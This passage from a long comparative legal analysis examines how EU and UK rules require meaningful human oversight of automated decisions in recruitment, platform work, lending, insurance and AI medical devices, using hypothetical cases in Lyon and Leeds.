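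A second difference is what the reviewer looks at. Both regulators use the example of an employee whose clocking-in data show lateness. In the ICO's version, an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. In the AP's version, the system marks a warehouse worker as underperforming, and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The AP wants assessors to have room to consider facts the algorithm never received, and warns that without it the decision may still be solely automated. The ICO's list refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", and a manager could satisfy that by rereading the same clocking-in record. The AP's approach offers more protection when the data are accurate but incomplete.

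The AP also addresses how the interface presents results. A red risk score can make an innocent person look guilty, and a figure that appears first can anchor the assessor's judgement. The AP suggests that assessors sometimes decide a case before they see the algorithm's result, so that the organisation can compare the two. It also suggests mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot assume every case deserves suspicion. These measures resemble what Article 14 of the AI Act, which the AP cites, requires of providers. The ICO requires trained reviewers, but its explanation of meaningful involvement does not cover how the interface should present a score.

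Assessors with formal authority may also be unable or reluctant to use it. The AP describes a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has never been shown how to correct the system. Assessors may hesitate to overrule an algorithm if they expect to be punished for a mistake. The ICO's criterion on authority could cover both cases, but only if an inspector checks more than the job description.

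The ICO's draft is easier to apply, however. A company can test its process against five criteria, while the AP says its dozens of questions are not a checklist and will not all suit every process. The ICO is also firmer on timing, records and spot checks. Clear guidance would help in the UK, where a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. For example, the ICO found that many employers described tools as decision support when the tools were making the decisions in practice.

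The two regulators may also disagree about simple software. The ICO does not treat every automated outcome as a decision by the system. If a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept and software refuses the others, the ICO considers that a human decision. The AP includes rule-based systems in its definition of an algorithm, although it thinks meaningful intervention is usually easier to arrange for them. If an online form rejects every applicant without a driving licence, a British employer might argue that its manager made that decision when writing the rule. A Dutch employer that followed the AP's paper would have more reason to ask whether someone should review rejected applicants, such as one who passes the driving test a week later.

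### AI agents

The ICO's criteria are harder to meet when an AI agent carries out a whole task. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, but this imposes no new duties. That month it also warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to fill a vacancy. The agent searches for candidates, ranks them and sends out rejections, and the manager reads a summary in the evening. Under the ICO's draft criteria, each rejection is solely automated, because the manager gave the instruction too early to affect any individual outcome and read the summary too late. To avoid making solely automated decisions, the agent would have to wait for somebody to consider each candidate before it sent a rejection, which would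 remove much of the reason for using it. A British employer can let the agent work alone if it provides the safeguards, whereas a French employer would need one of the three exceptions.

### Stricter EU rules for platform work

The EU has gone beyond the GDPR for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 has its own rules on human oversight, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. What a courier can demand therefore depends on national law and on whether the country met the deadline.

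Article 10 of the directive requires a human to take any decision that restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account or contract, or does equivalent harm. The platform cannot avoid this requirement by relying on a contract clause or the worker's consent, as it might under Article 22 of the GDPR. Rijo links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. This protection addresses the AP's concern about assessors who fear punishment, and Article 26 of the AI Act has no equivalent. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how individual decisions affect the people who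 work through it.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and a review of decisions, and platforms must reply in writing to a review request within two weeks. Both articles cover decisions that automated systems take or support. This is a major difference from the GDPR, because a platform does not escape the duties by having a manager confirm what the software recommends. However, the directive does not define how much thought the human must give to a suspension, so national courts could still face arguments about managers who approve hundreds of suspensions a day.

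The UK has no counterpart. A platform there may let software suspend a courier if the platform uses no special category data, has a lawful basis and offers the safeguards in Article 22C. The courier can then ask for human review, but may have no income in the meantime.

### A recruiter who confirms 300 rejections an hour

A hypothetical employer uses the same software in its Lyon and Leeds offices to score job applications. The software marks everyone below a certain score for rejection. In each office, a recruiter sees the applicant's name, the score and a "confirm" button that sends the rejection email. Each recruiter confirms 300 rejections an hour, or one every 12 seconds. In a six-hour day, the recruiter might overturn one of 1,800 rejections.

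The low number of overturned rejections proves little by itself, since the software could be right almost every time. The 12 seconds and the missing application are much stronger evidence, because they leave the recruiter with the power to disagree but nothing to base a disagreement on.

Under the EU GDPR, the Lyon rejections are very likely solely automated, because the recruiter's click is a token review, and recruitment is one of the regulation's examples of a significant effect. The employer therefore needs an exception. Consent is a weak choice, since applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse. The contract exception is more promising, because the 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. At 1,800 rejections a day, this employer could reach that volume within a month. But it would have to admit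 that the software takes the decisions, and offer applicants human intervention and a way to contest the result.

**UK GDPR.** The Leeds rejections are also solely automated, because they fail the ICO's criteria for similar reasons. Here the employer needs no exception, provided that it has a lawful basis, offers the four safeguards, and uses software that processes no special category data. If an applicant's health affects the score, the stricter conditions apply. The recruiter's clicks bring the employer no legal benefit, and they may do harm if managers believe that a human is making the decisions and so fail to offer the safeguards.

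The software is high-risk under the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply in Lyon from December 2027 unless the software is exempt as an older model. Neither article prohibits 12-second reviews. But a screen that does not show the application does little to help anyone interpret a score, and an employer that sets such a pace would struggle to show that it supports its overseers. Neither article applies in Leeds unless the results are used in the EU.

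Now suppose the employer changes the process so that recruiters read the whole application before they see the score, can ask for missing information, and record their reasons. This takes three minutes per application, so one recruiter handles 20 an hour, and the employer needs 15 recruiters to keep up the old pace.

| | 12 seconds, score only | Three minutes, full application |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR (Lyon) | Solely automated, so unlawful without an exception | Outside Article 22 |
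| UK GDPR (Leeds) | Solely automated, so lawful with safeguards | Outside the restrictions and safeguards in Articles 22B and 22C |
| AI Act (Lyon, from December 2027) | High-risk, with oversight that probably falls short | Still high-risk, with duties that are easier to meet |

With the better process, the special data protection rules on automated decisions no longer apply in both cities, although general rights, such as access to one's own data, remain. Rejected applicants lose the right under those rules to a second human decision, on the assumption that a person really made the first one. They lose it even if the recruiter misread their application.

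Once the human involvement is meaningful, the Lyon office still has duties under the AI Act, including the duty to tell applicants about the system, while the Leeds office has no equivalent duties. The Leeds office also has less reason to pay for 15 recruiters, since it can lawfully leave the rejections to the software and keep a few people to handle applicants who object.

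## Banking, credit and insurance

Banks and insurers were closely supervised long before they used AI, so the EU and the UK could both build on existing rules about governance, models and the treatment of customers. From December 2027, the AI Act will add oversight duties for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds firms, and some of their executives, responsible for how their software affects customers.

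### Which financial uses are high-risk in the EU

Annex III of the AI Act lists two uses specific to finance. One is assessing people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except when the purpose is to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Software that prices car insurance, sorts claims or assesses a loan to a company falls under neither.

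The Act lets financial firms meet some of its duties through rules they already follow. A bank must monitor the high-risk systems it uses, but it meets this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. A bank that develops its own system can meet most of the Act's quality management duty in the same way. It can also keep the required logs and documents with its other regulatory records.

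The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for bank supervision, compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. But the law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the EBA also found the Act offers no relief on human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even where financial law already has extensive requirements. A bank could therefore have a model committee, a validation team and a full audit trail, and still breach the Act because its loan officers lack the authority to override a score.

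The EBA's concern about oversight goes beyond high-risk systems. In May 2026 its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, said it was meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee work increasingly handled by AI. This work included repetitive middle- and back-office tasks, most of which Annex III does not cover. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) contrasts her remark with bank executives' enthusiasm for using AI to reduce staff.

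### EIOPA's approach to other insurance systems

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) has written more about oversight than the EBA, but its guidance is for systems outside the high-risk rules. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI that is neither banned nor high-risk, so it covers car insurance pricing but not life or health insurance pricing.

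EIOPA divides human oversight among the insurer's existing functions:

- The board is responsible for the overall use of AI, and its members must know enough about how the company uses it and what could go wrong.
- Compliance and audit staff verify that this use is lawful.
- The data protection officer verifies the handling of personal data.
- Actuaries control the systems within their own remit, such as those that help to calculate reserves.

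Insurers may also appoint an AI officer or outsource some oversight tasks, but they remain responsible. Staff need training suited to their roles, and their oversight should help identify bias. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, which would apply to a high-risk system, EIOPA does not ask for a person who can override an individual price or a rejected claim.

Oversight should be proportionate to risk, so a system with little effect on customers needs little of it. Where a system is too complex to explain fully and has no suitable alternative, EIOPA suggests more human oversight to compensate. This can work if the reviewer has other evidence. An employee who checks a rejected claim for water damage can look at the photographs and the plumber's invoice without knowing how the software reached its answer. A car insurance premium based on hundreds of variables is much harder to check because the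 employee has no comparable evidence.

EIOPA says the opinion creates no new requirements. Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, questioned whether the draft fully reflected this. EIOPA plans to examine in August 2027, two years after publication, how national supervisors are applying the opinion.

### How British rules create oversight duties

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that British regulators rely on existing frameworks for all financial AI, including credit scoring. Most of the oversight duties come from three of these frameworks, none of which requires a firm to name an overseer for each system.

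The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must also check whether customers get those outcomes, as the FCA stressed in a July 2026 review of firms' monitoring. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA lets smaller firms use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm. If arrears rise among customers whose loans were approved by software, the lender has to find out why and respond, which requires somebody who understands the software and can change it or switch it off.

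The Senior Managers Regime adds a personal duty. Firms must make named executives, approved by the FCA, responsible for key areas and set out each executive's responsibilities in a formal statement. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the executive may have to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive who never asked how often the lending software was wrong would struggle to show this.

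It is not always obvious which executive is responsible for a firm's use of AI. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, told a parliamentary inquiry that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects many firms to look to their chief operations function, which normally covers technology. But the heads of risk and lending also make decisions about a credit model, so a bad outcome may involve all three.

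The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, comes closest to oversight of each system. The PRA expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor their performance. A senior manager takes overall responsibility for the framework. However, validators test how a model performs across many cases, and do not have to review an applicant's file before the bank refuses credit. The statement applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so it excludes many smaller lenders and all insurers.

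These frameworks cover more kinds of software than the AI Act does. SS1/23 applies to a bank's models whether or not they count as AI. The Act applies only to AI, and EIOPA quotes Commission guidelines under which some systems built on long-established methods, such as logistic regression, fall outside the Act's definition. Lenders have used logistic regression for credit scoring for decades. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same applicant on similar evidence, but only one would be subject to the Act's oversight duties.

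### The Mills Review

On 6 July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA had commissioned it from Sheldon Mills, one of its outgoing executives. The review drew on 140 written submissions, eight focus groups, a survey of 5,026 UK adults, and meetings with industry, consumer groups and regulators.

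Mills describes five roles that a person can play as AI takes on more of the work, and considers how well the Senior Managers Regime works for each. The lending examples below illustrate the roles.

| Human role | Division of work | Example in lending | How the Senior Managers Regime copes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | An underwriter asks for a summary of bank statements | Works well |
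| Collaborator | Human and AI work together | They build an affordability assessment step by step | Works well |
| Consultant | AI recommends and the human decides | The software suggests a refusal and gives reasons | Works well, but may need effective human challenge |
| Approver | AI prepares and the human authorises | The software drafts the decision and the underwriter releases it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
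| Observer | AI acts within limits and the human monitors | The software grants and refuses loans by itself | Meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

The Mills review generally describes the consultant role as one in which a human makes the decision, but in one of its lending examples the underwriters only "guide edge cases". If the underwriters never see the routine applications, no human decides them. The ICO would probably treat those decisions as solely automated under its draft guidance, even though the review places the consultant role two steps below full delegation.

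Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a lender already assesses loans automatically and replaces its old rules with AI, the human role stays the same. For oversight, the important change is in what people do, which can happen without new software.

The review concludes that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound" but comes under strain as people become approvers and observers. No firm argued for changing the accountability model, but firms wanted clearer guidance, especially on what counts as a reasonable step when software acts by itself. This is good evidence of how firms understand their duties, but weaker evidence that the framework protects customers. Firms have a reason to prefer rules they have already paid to comply with, and Mills helped to build the Consumer Duty. The submissions also cannot show how often human reviewers notice the software's errors.

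The review is more cautious on that last point than in its headline finding. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or trust the output too readily. A firm therefore has to do more than say that a person is "in the loop". It has to decide what that person does and sees, when they can intervene, and how they record a challenge and escalate a problem. These steps would cover much of what Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require, but in the UK they are advice.

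Priority recommendation 3 deals with more autonomous models. Mills recommends that the FCA consider tracking how far firms move towards the approver and observer roles, and explaining how the Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime apply in those roles. Mills also says the FCA should expect firms to test systems in live use and detect when they go outside their limits. If supervisors find that explaining how the rules apply is not enough, the FCA should consider changing them. The FCA's board and executive decide whether to act on any of these recommendations.

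In the review, Mills finds that countries broadly agree on principles for AI but are diverging in how they regulate it. International bodies such as the Financial Stability Board have published guidance but do not yet aim for comprehensive standards. A bank that operates in both London and Frankfurt therefore cannot expect a global standard to reconcile its UK and EU oversight duties soon.

### What the FCA has published since

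FOW (2026) reported that the FCA promised in June 2026 to publish examples of good and poor practice later that year. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) saw a shift that June from theoretical frameworks to practical expectations, including evidence that firms' controls work.

The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026). It drew them from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support. In a briefing carried by LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the document as help with applying the existing framework. The document also warns of overreliance on AI providers, according to O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026). Overreliance matters for oversight because a lender that buys its scoring model may not be able to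 see why the model has changed. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

Examples of good practice can influence what counts as a reasonable step, even though they are not rules. An executive whose firm repeated a published example of poor practice would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

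### A lender that stops approving each loan

A hypothetical lender receives 400 applications a day for personal loans in France and the same number in the UK. In each country, software assesses every application and eight underwriters approve or reject its proposed decisions. Each underwriter handles 50 applications a day, spending about nine minutes on each. The lender then lets the software make every decision, and the underwriters who remain go from being approvers to observers, in Mills's terms. Two stay in each country to watch a dashboard, read a random sample of 20 decisions a day, and step in if the refusal rate leaves its normal range.

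Some months later, a payroll company changes the layout of its payslips. The software misreads them and wrongly refuses five applicants a day. The refusal rate rises by 1.25 percentage points, which could easily pass for normal variation. On any given day, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of the five appears in the sample. On average, the underwriters would first see a wrong refusal after four or five working days, when the software had wrongly refused about 22 people, and they might take it for an isolated mistake. The old process could have caught the error on the first morning if the underwriters had read the payslips.

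In France, the lender needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody now takes part in the individual decisions. Contractual necessity is hard to argue when the lender's own staff were making the same decisions a month earlier. The lender could ask for explicit consent, ideally offering a human decision to anyone who declines. Buying the score from a credit agency might not help, given the SCHUFA ruling.

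The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets applicants ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision when a credit assessment involves automated processing. Unlike the GDPR safeguard, this right applies even if an underwriter took part in the original decision.

From December 2027 the AI Act will also apply, unless the software is exempt as an older model. The Act does not require anyone to approve each loan. The lender may meet the general duty to monitor the system through its existing governance, but Article 26 still applies to how it chooses and supports the two underwriters. If the underwriters can see only the refusal rate and 20 files a day, the lender may struggle to show that its oversight is effective.

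In the UK, the lender can make the change without a GDPR exception, subject to the usual conditions and safeguards, and the FCA's rules do not require a person to approve each loan. But the executive responsible for lending now depends on two underwriters and a dashboard for evidence that the software works. Before signing off the change, a careful executive would ask how quickly the sample would reveal a fault, and might decide to check 20 refusals a day instead of 20 decisions of any kind. If the software normally refuses a quarter of applicants, checking only refusals would raise the daily chance of seeing one of the five wrong refusals to about 65%.

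| Question | AI Act (France, from December 2027) | Financial rules (UK, now) |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the duty? | The software's provider and the lender | The lender and the executive responsible for the area |
| What must the human be able to do? | Understand and interpret the output, override it and stop the system | No fixed list, but enough to prevent breaches and respond to harm |
| When must the human be able to do it? | While the system is in use | No set point, but the lender must monitor outcomes |
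| What proof is required? | Technical documentation, logs, and overseers with training and authority | Evidence of customer outcomes and reasonable steps, plus model validation at banks covered by SS1/23 |
| What follows a failure? | A fine on the provider or lender of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | A fine on the lender, and a fine or ban for the executive |

In both countries, the 22 people could ask for a human review, but many would assume they did not qualify for a loan.

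### Whether finance is where the two regimes are closest

For insurance systems outside the high-risk category, the EU and UK approaches are largely similar. EIOPA and the British regulators both start from existing law, hold the company's leaders responsible, adjust their expectations to the risk and let the company decide who does what. A motor insurer with offices in Dublin and Belfast could probably use one governance process for its pricing software in both. For banks and insurers, the national financial supervisor also normally enforces the AI Act, so questions about oversight will often come from people who already know the firm.

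The EU and UK may also be converging on personal responsibility. The EU's revised Capital Requirements Directive, which has applied since January 2026, requires banks to draw up individual statements of duties for their top managers. These resemble the UK's statements of responsibilities but do not create the same personal duty to take reasonable steps.

For credit scoring and life and health insurance, however, the AI Act specifies what the overseer of each system must be able to do, and existing governance rules do not replace that requirement. The gap between the EU and UK regimes is therefore likely to widen in December 2027, when the requirement starts to apply to these uses, which the EU considers the most dangerous financial decisions for individuals.

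Defenders of the British approach can reply that personal accountability leads to the same oversight, because executives who could lose their careers have a strong reason to appoint competent reviewers and give them enough time. A lender could satisfy the wording of the AI Act with a trained underwriter and an override button, and its chief executive would face no personal penalty under the Act if nobody ever used the button.

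But an executive can take reasonable steps and still leave customers with nobody who can correct a mistake. In the loan example, the head of lending might have commissioned a validation report, approved the sampling plan and read a monthly summary. Those steps could all be reasonable, yet the software would still have wrongly refused 22 people before anyone saw an error. Mills points to the same problem in the observer role, where accountability remains clear but becomes "harder to exercise". The regulator can identify the responsible executive, but that person may have had little practical control over the decisions.

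Personal accountability and oversight of each system are therefore different safeguards, and a lender could use both. The accountable executive can decide how many underwriters to keep and what they see on their screens, but only an underwriter who opens the file can notice that the software has misread a payslip.

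## Medical devices and clinical care

The EU and UK both regulate most diagnostic software as a medical device, and the British rules grew out of EU law. The two sets of rules will differ more from August 2028, when the EU's AI Act starts to require makers of AI devices to design them for human oversight. The UK has no equivalent requirement, but it plans to accept EU-certified devices indefinitely, so British hospitals will often use products designed to meet the EU requirement.

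### How EU device law and the AI Act apply together

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most Class I devices check their own compliance. For the higher classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before the maker can put the CE mark on it and sell it. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient. A notified body would therefore have to assess an AI tool that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays.

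According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need assessment by a notified body are also high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act does not change their device class. MDCG 2025-6 is joint guidance on medical device law and the AI Act from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents national device authorities, and the AI Board, which does the same for the AI Act. The European Commission announced it in June 2025 (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025).

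Device law already requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider users' training and working conditions. These rules deal mainly with people who misuse a working device. Article 14 of the AI Act also covers errors by the tool itself, such as when a radiologist uses it as instructed and it misses a tumour. The maker must enable the radiologist to interpret the result correctly and disregard it if necessary.

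OpenRegulatory explains that device makers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system, technical documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring after sale instead of running a separate compliance process, provided that they fully meet both sets of requirements. The notified body that reviews the clinical evidence for an X-ray tool could then also review whether the tool's screen helps a radiologist to question the result. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, confirms the single procedure in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, but warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can do this work.

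### Attempts to move medical devices out of the high-risk rules

The device industry wanted to meet the AI Act's requirements through device law alone. During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The final deal did not include this change, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe complained that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not.

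Team-NB thinks the choice of section doesn't change what developers must do, because moving to Section B would have transferred the same requirements into device law. That may be right for Article 14. But Article 26 requires hospitals to give overseers training, authority and support, and device law mainly regulates the companies that make and sell devices. Under Section B, the hospitals' duty could have been lost without a replacement.

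The question may return because, as Osborne Clarke explains, on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that includes the same move to Section B. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, so the deal in May did not settle it. The Commission may also still limit the oversight requirement for devices. A company designing an X-ray tool for sale in late 2028 therefore has to prepare for Article 14 without knowing whether all of it will apply.

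### British device rules and the AI Airlock

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Like the EU's current rules, these regulations sort devices by risk and require outside assessment for the higher classes, but they are older and place much software in a lower class. Many AI products are in Class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. No outside body checks before these products are sold whether a clinician can understand or question their output.

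The government is replacing the 2002 rules in stages. *Implementation of the future regulations* says that in 2025 the government updated the requirements for monitoring devices after sale, and that in 2026 it would introduce new requirements for approval before sale. The 2002 rules require makers to reduce the risk of use errors, but contain nothing like Article 14's list of what an overseer must be able to do.

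The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which developers test products under the regulator's supervision. Its third phase opened for applications in October 2026 and will explore how to monitor AI devices once hospitals are using them. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the results will help shape MHRA guidance.

This kind of monitoring can catch problems that a clinician reading one X-ray at a time would miss. Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 people with lung cancer a year, and a software update raises the number of tumours the tool misses from five to eight. Nobody is likely to notice three extra misses spread over a year and several radiologists. If 50 similar hospitals pooled their results, the 150 extra misses would be much harder to overlook. However, counting misses requires finding out later which patients had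 cancer, and a cancer that the radiologist also missed may not come to light for years.

### How far Great Britain accepts EU-certified devices

Great Britain currently accepts CE-marked devices until June 2030 at the latest, according to the MHRA's consultation document *Medical devices regulations*. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced that it would accept devices indefinitely if they comply with the EU's current device regulations. Manufacturers would not need an additional British review before sale. The change still requires legislation and Parliament's approval, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026).

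The decision effectively abandons a plan to make CE-marked products obtain a separate British mark by 2030, according to Law (2026) in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*. It removes the need for dual approval for around 90% of devices, according to InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*. Northern Ireland already follows EU device rules (Covington, *UK MHRA announces consultation on the indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices*, 2026).

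Some low-risk products may be an exception. Under the proposal the MHRA consulted on in February, a device that its maker had self-declared in the EU would need a full British assessment if British rules put it in a higher class (Mondaq's *MHRA launches targeted consultation on indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices*). This should not affect a cancer-detection tool, which must already be assessed by a notified body in the EU.

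Once the AI Act's rules for devices apply, a new AI device will normally need to meet both EU device law and Article 14 to carry the CE mark. A hospital in Leeds that buys the device gets the same screen, warnings and override as a hospital in Lyon. The maker could build a British version without these features, but for most companies one version will be cheaper, because they would have to pay for a second product and the EU certificate might not cover it.

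When Britain accepts a device designed to EU requirements, the duties that EU law places on the device's users do not apply in Britain. Article 26 will not require the Leeds hospital to train its radiologists or give them enough time to disagree with the tool. The MHRA is also unlikely to enforce Article 14, since the planned British rule depends on compliance with EU device law. A company that sells only in Great Britain can still use the British route and ignore Article 14.

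Any later change to the EU rules would also take effect in Britain, although the UK would have no vote on it. If the revision of the device regulations weakens the oversight requirements, manufacturers could sell less carefully designed products in both markets.

### What the National Commission says about clinicians' responsibility

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The commission published its report on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but this does not make them law. Robinson reports that a full plan for carrying them out is due by spring 2027, and that the MHRA should publish draft guidance on devices that change over time by the end of December.

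The commission recommends that makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct duties. Contracts between makers and providers should state who controls which risks. The aim is to keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as quoted by HTN. The commission also wants a set of tools to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a particular AI product, and fines for makers that break the rules.

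The commission's recommendation closest to Article 14 is that the MHRA should advise makers on considering human factors, meaning how people work with equipment, when they design and test AI devices. HSSIB, which investigates safety in English healthcare, strongly welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). But a hospital would have less to rely on if a maker ignored guidance than if it ignored a legal requirement.

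In another proposal, the MHRA would authorise new AI models in stages. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals could at first use a model only under close human supervision, and the maker would gain fuller authorisation by showing that the model was safe. The staff who supervise the model would also produce the evidence for relaxing that supervision, so they would need to record the errors they caught as well as correct them.

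The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, said they were open to AI in their care only if it was safe, overseen by humans and used with their knowledge. In separate workshops, 78 members of the public made accuracy their top priority and treated human oversight as a critical condition. These findings are good evidence of what patients want, but they cannot show that a doctor's check makes a diagnosis more accurate. If a tool performed better alone than with a doctor, patients could not have both human oversight and the most accurate diagnosis.

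The commission's plans could go further than the AI Act on informing patients. The Act's duty to inform people covers only Annex III systems, but an X-ray tool is high-risk under Annex I, so a patient in Lyon would have to rely on data protection and national health law to find out about the tool.

### Clinicians' duties under existing British law

For now, negligence law determines much of what British clinicians must do when they use AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement in July on how English law applies to harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the *Bolam* test will remain central. Under this test, clinicians are not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

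Under the test, a clinician who does not understand an AI tool well enough, or does not oversee its output appropriately, risks a finding of negligence. But a radiologist might also be negligent for refusing to use a tool that is good at finding tumours. The standard will depend on what other radiologists do. If most of them came to accept a tool's results after a quick glance, a court might find it harder to call this negligent, unless it thought the practice illogical.

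NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, advises clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. It considers claims far more likely to be made against the NHS organisation than against the developer. Its schemes cover staff who use AI to treat NHS patients as part of their job, even without approval, but do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

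eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, has warned that doctors should not automatically bear liability for a tool that someone else developed or supplied. The commission's proposed contracts would partly address this concern by helping hospitals recover money from makers, but doctors would still owe their patients a duty of care.

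Doctors also answer to their professional regulator, the General Medical Council, which can seek to restrict or end their right to practise. In January 2026 it published a resource on how its existing standards apply to AI and other new technologies, according to the NHS list *A-Z resources*. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health professions' regulators, said in response to the commission that professionals need clarity about what is expected of them. It will consider how the regulators can coordinate on this.

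### AI note-taking

Many clinicians now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes. The MHRA says that a tool is not a medical device under the current rules if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Device law therefore imposes no oversight requirements on it. In the EU, a note-taking tool that was not a medical device would also fall outside the product route to high-risk status.

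Mistakes in AI-drafted notes can still harm patients. A doctor who approves 20 letters at the end of a clinic may overlook one that gives the wrong dose, and the next doctor may prescribe it. HTN reports that the MHRA tells users of AI note-taking tools to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment, which leaves the choice of safeguards to hospitals and surgeries. In *Artificial intelligence guidance for health and care professionals*, the NHS tells staff to raise concerns about an AI tool's results within their organisation. HSSIB has opened an investigation into note-taking tools in hospitals because it thinks their effects on patient safety are not fully understood.

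### An AI reader of chest X-rays in Lyon and Leeds

Suppose an Irish company launches an AI tool that reads chest X-rays in late 2028, and hospitals in Lyon and Leeds buy it. The device has a CE mark, British legislation accepting such devices is in force, and Article 14 applies in full. The tool marks suspicious areas and classifies each X-ray as low-risk or suspicious.

The company designs the screen to meet Article 14 of the AI Act. The screen hides the tool's result until the radiologist has recorded a first impression, and the instructions list the kinds of tumour that the tool often misses. A notified body assesses these measures, and both hospitals receive them. If the software also let hospitals show the result immediately, but the instructions advised against it, the Lyon hospital would breach Article 26 by showing it early. The Leeds hospital has no duty under the AI Act to follow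 the instructions, but it would have to defend its choice if a patient sued. NHS safety standards also require English health organisations to assess the clinical risks of software they introduce.

In both Lyon and Leeds, it is mainly the hospital that trains radiologists to use AI. Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes this a legal duty in Lyon. NHS Resolution advises English hospitals to train staff in a tool's use and limitations, and to keep records of the training. The Royal College of Radiologists also plans to support a national lecture series on AI for all doctors. Training in Leeds might be better than in Lyon, but the UK has no equivalent of Article 26 under which a regulator could fine the hospital if the training was poor.

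**Who answers for a missed cancer?** Each hospital gives a radiologist five hours to read 200 X-rays, or 90 seconds each. The tool classes 140 as low-risk, and managers tell the radiologist to spend only 30 seconds on each of those. That leaves nearly four minutes for each of the 60 suspicious ones, which may well help to find more cancers overall. But the tool and the radiologist both miss a small tumour partly hidden by a rib on one of the low-risk X-rays, and another doctor finds the cancer 14 months later.

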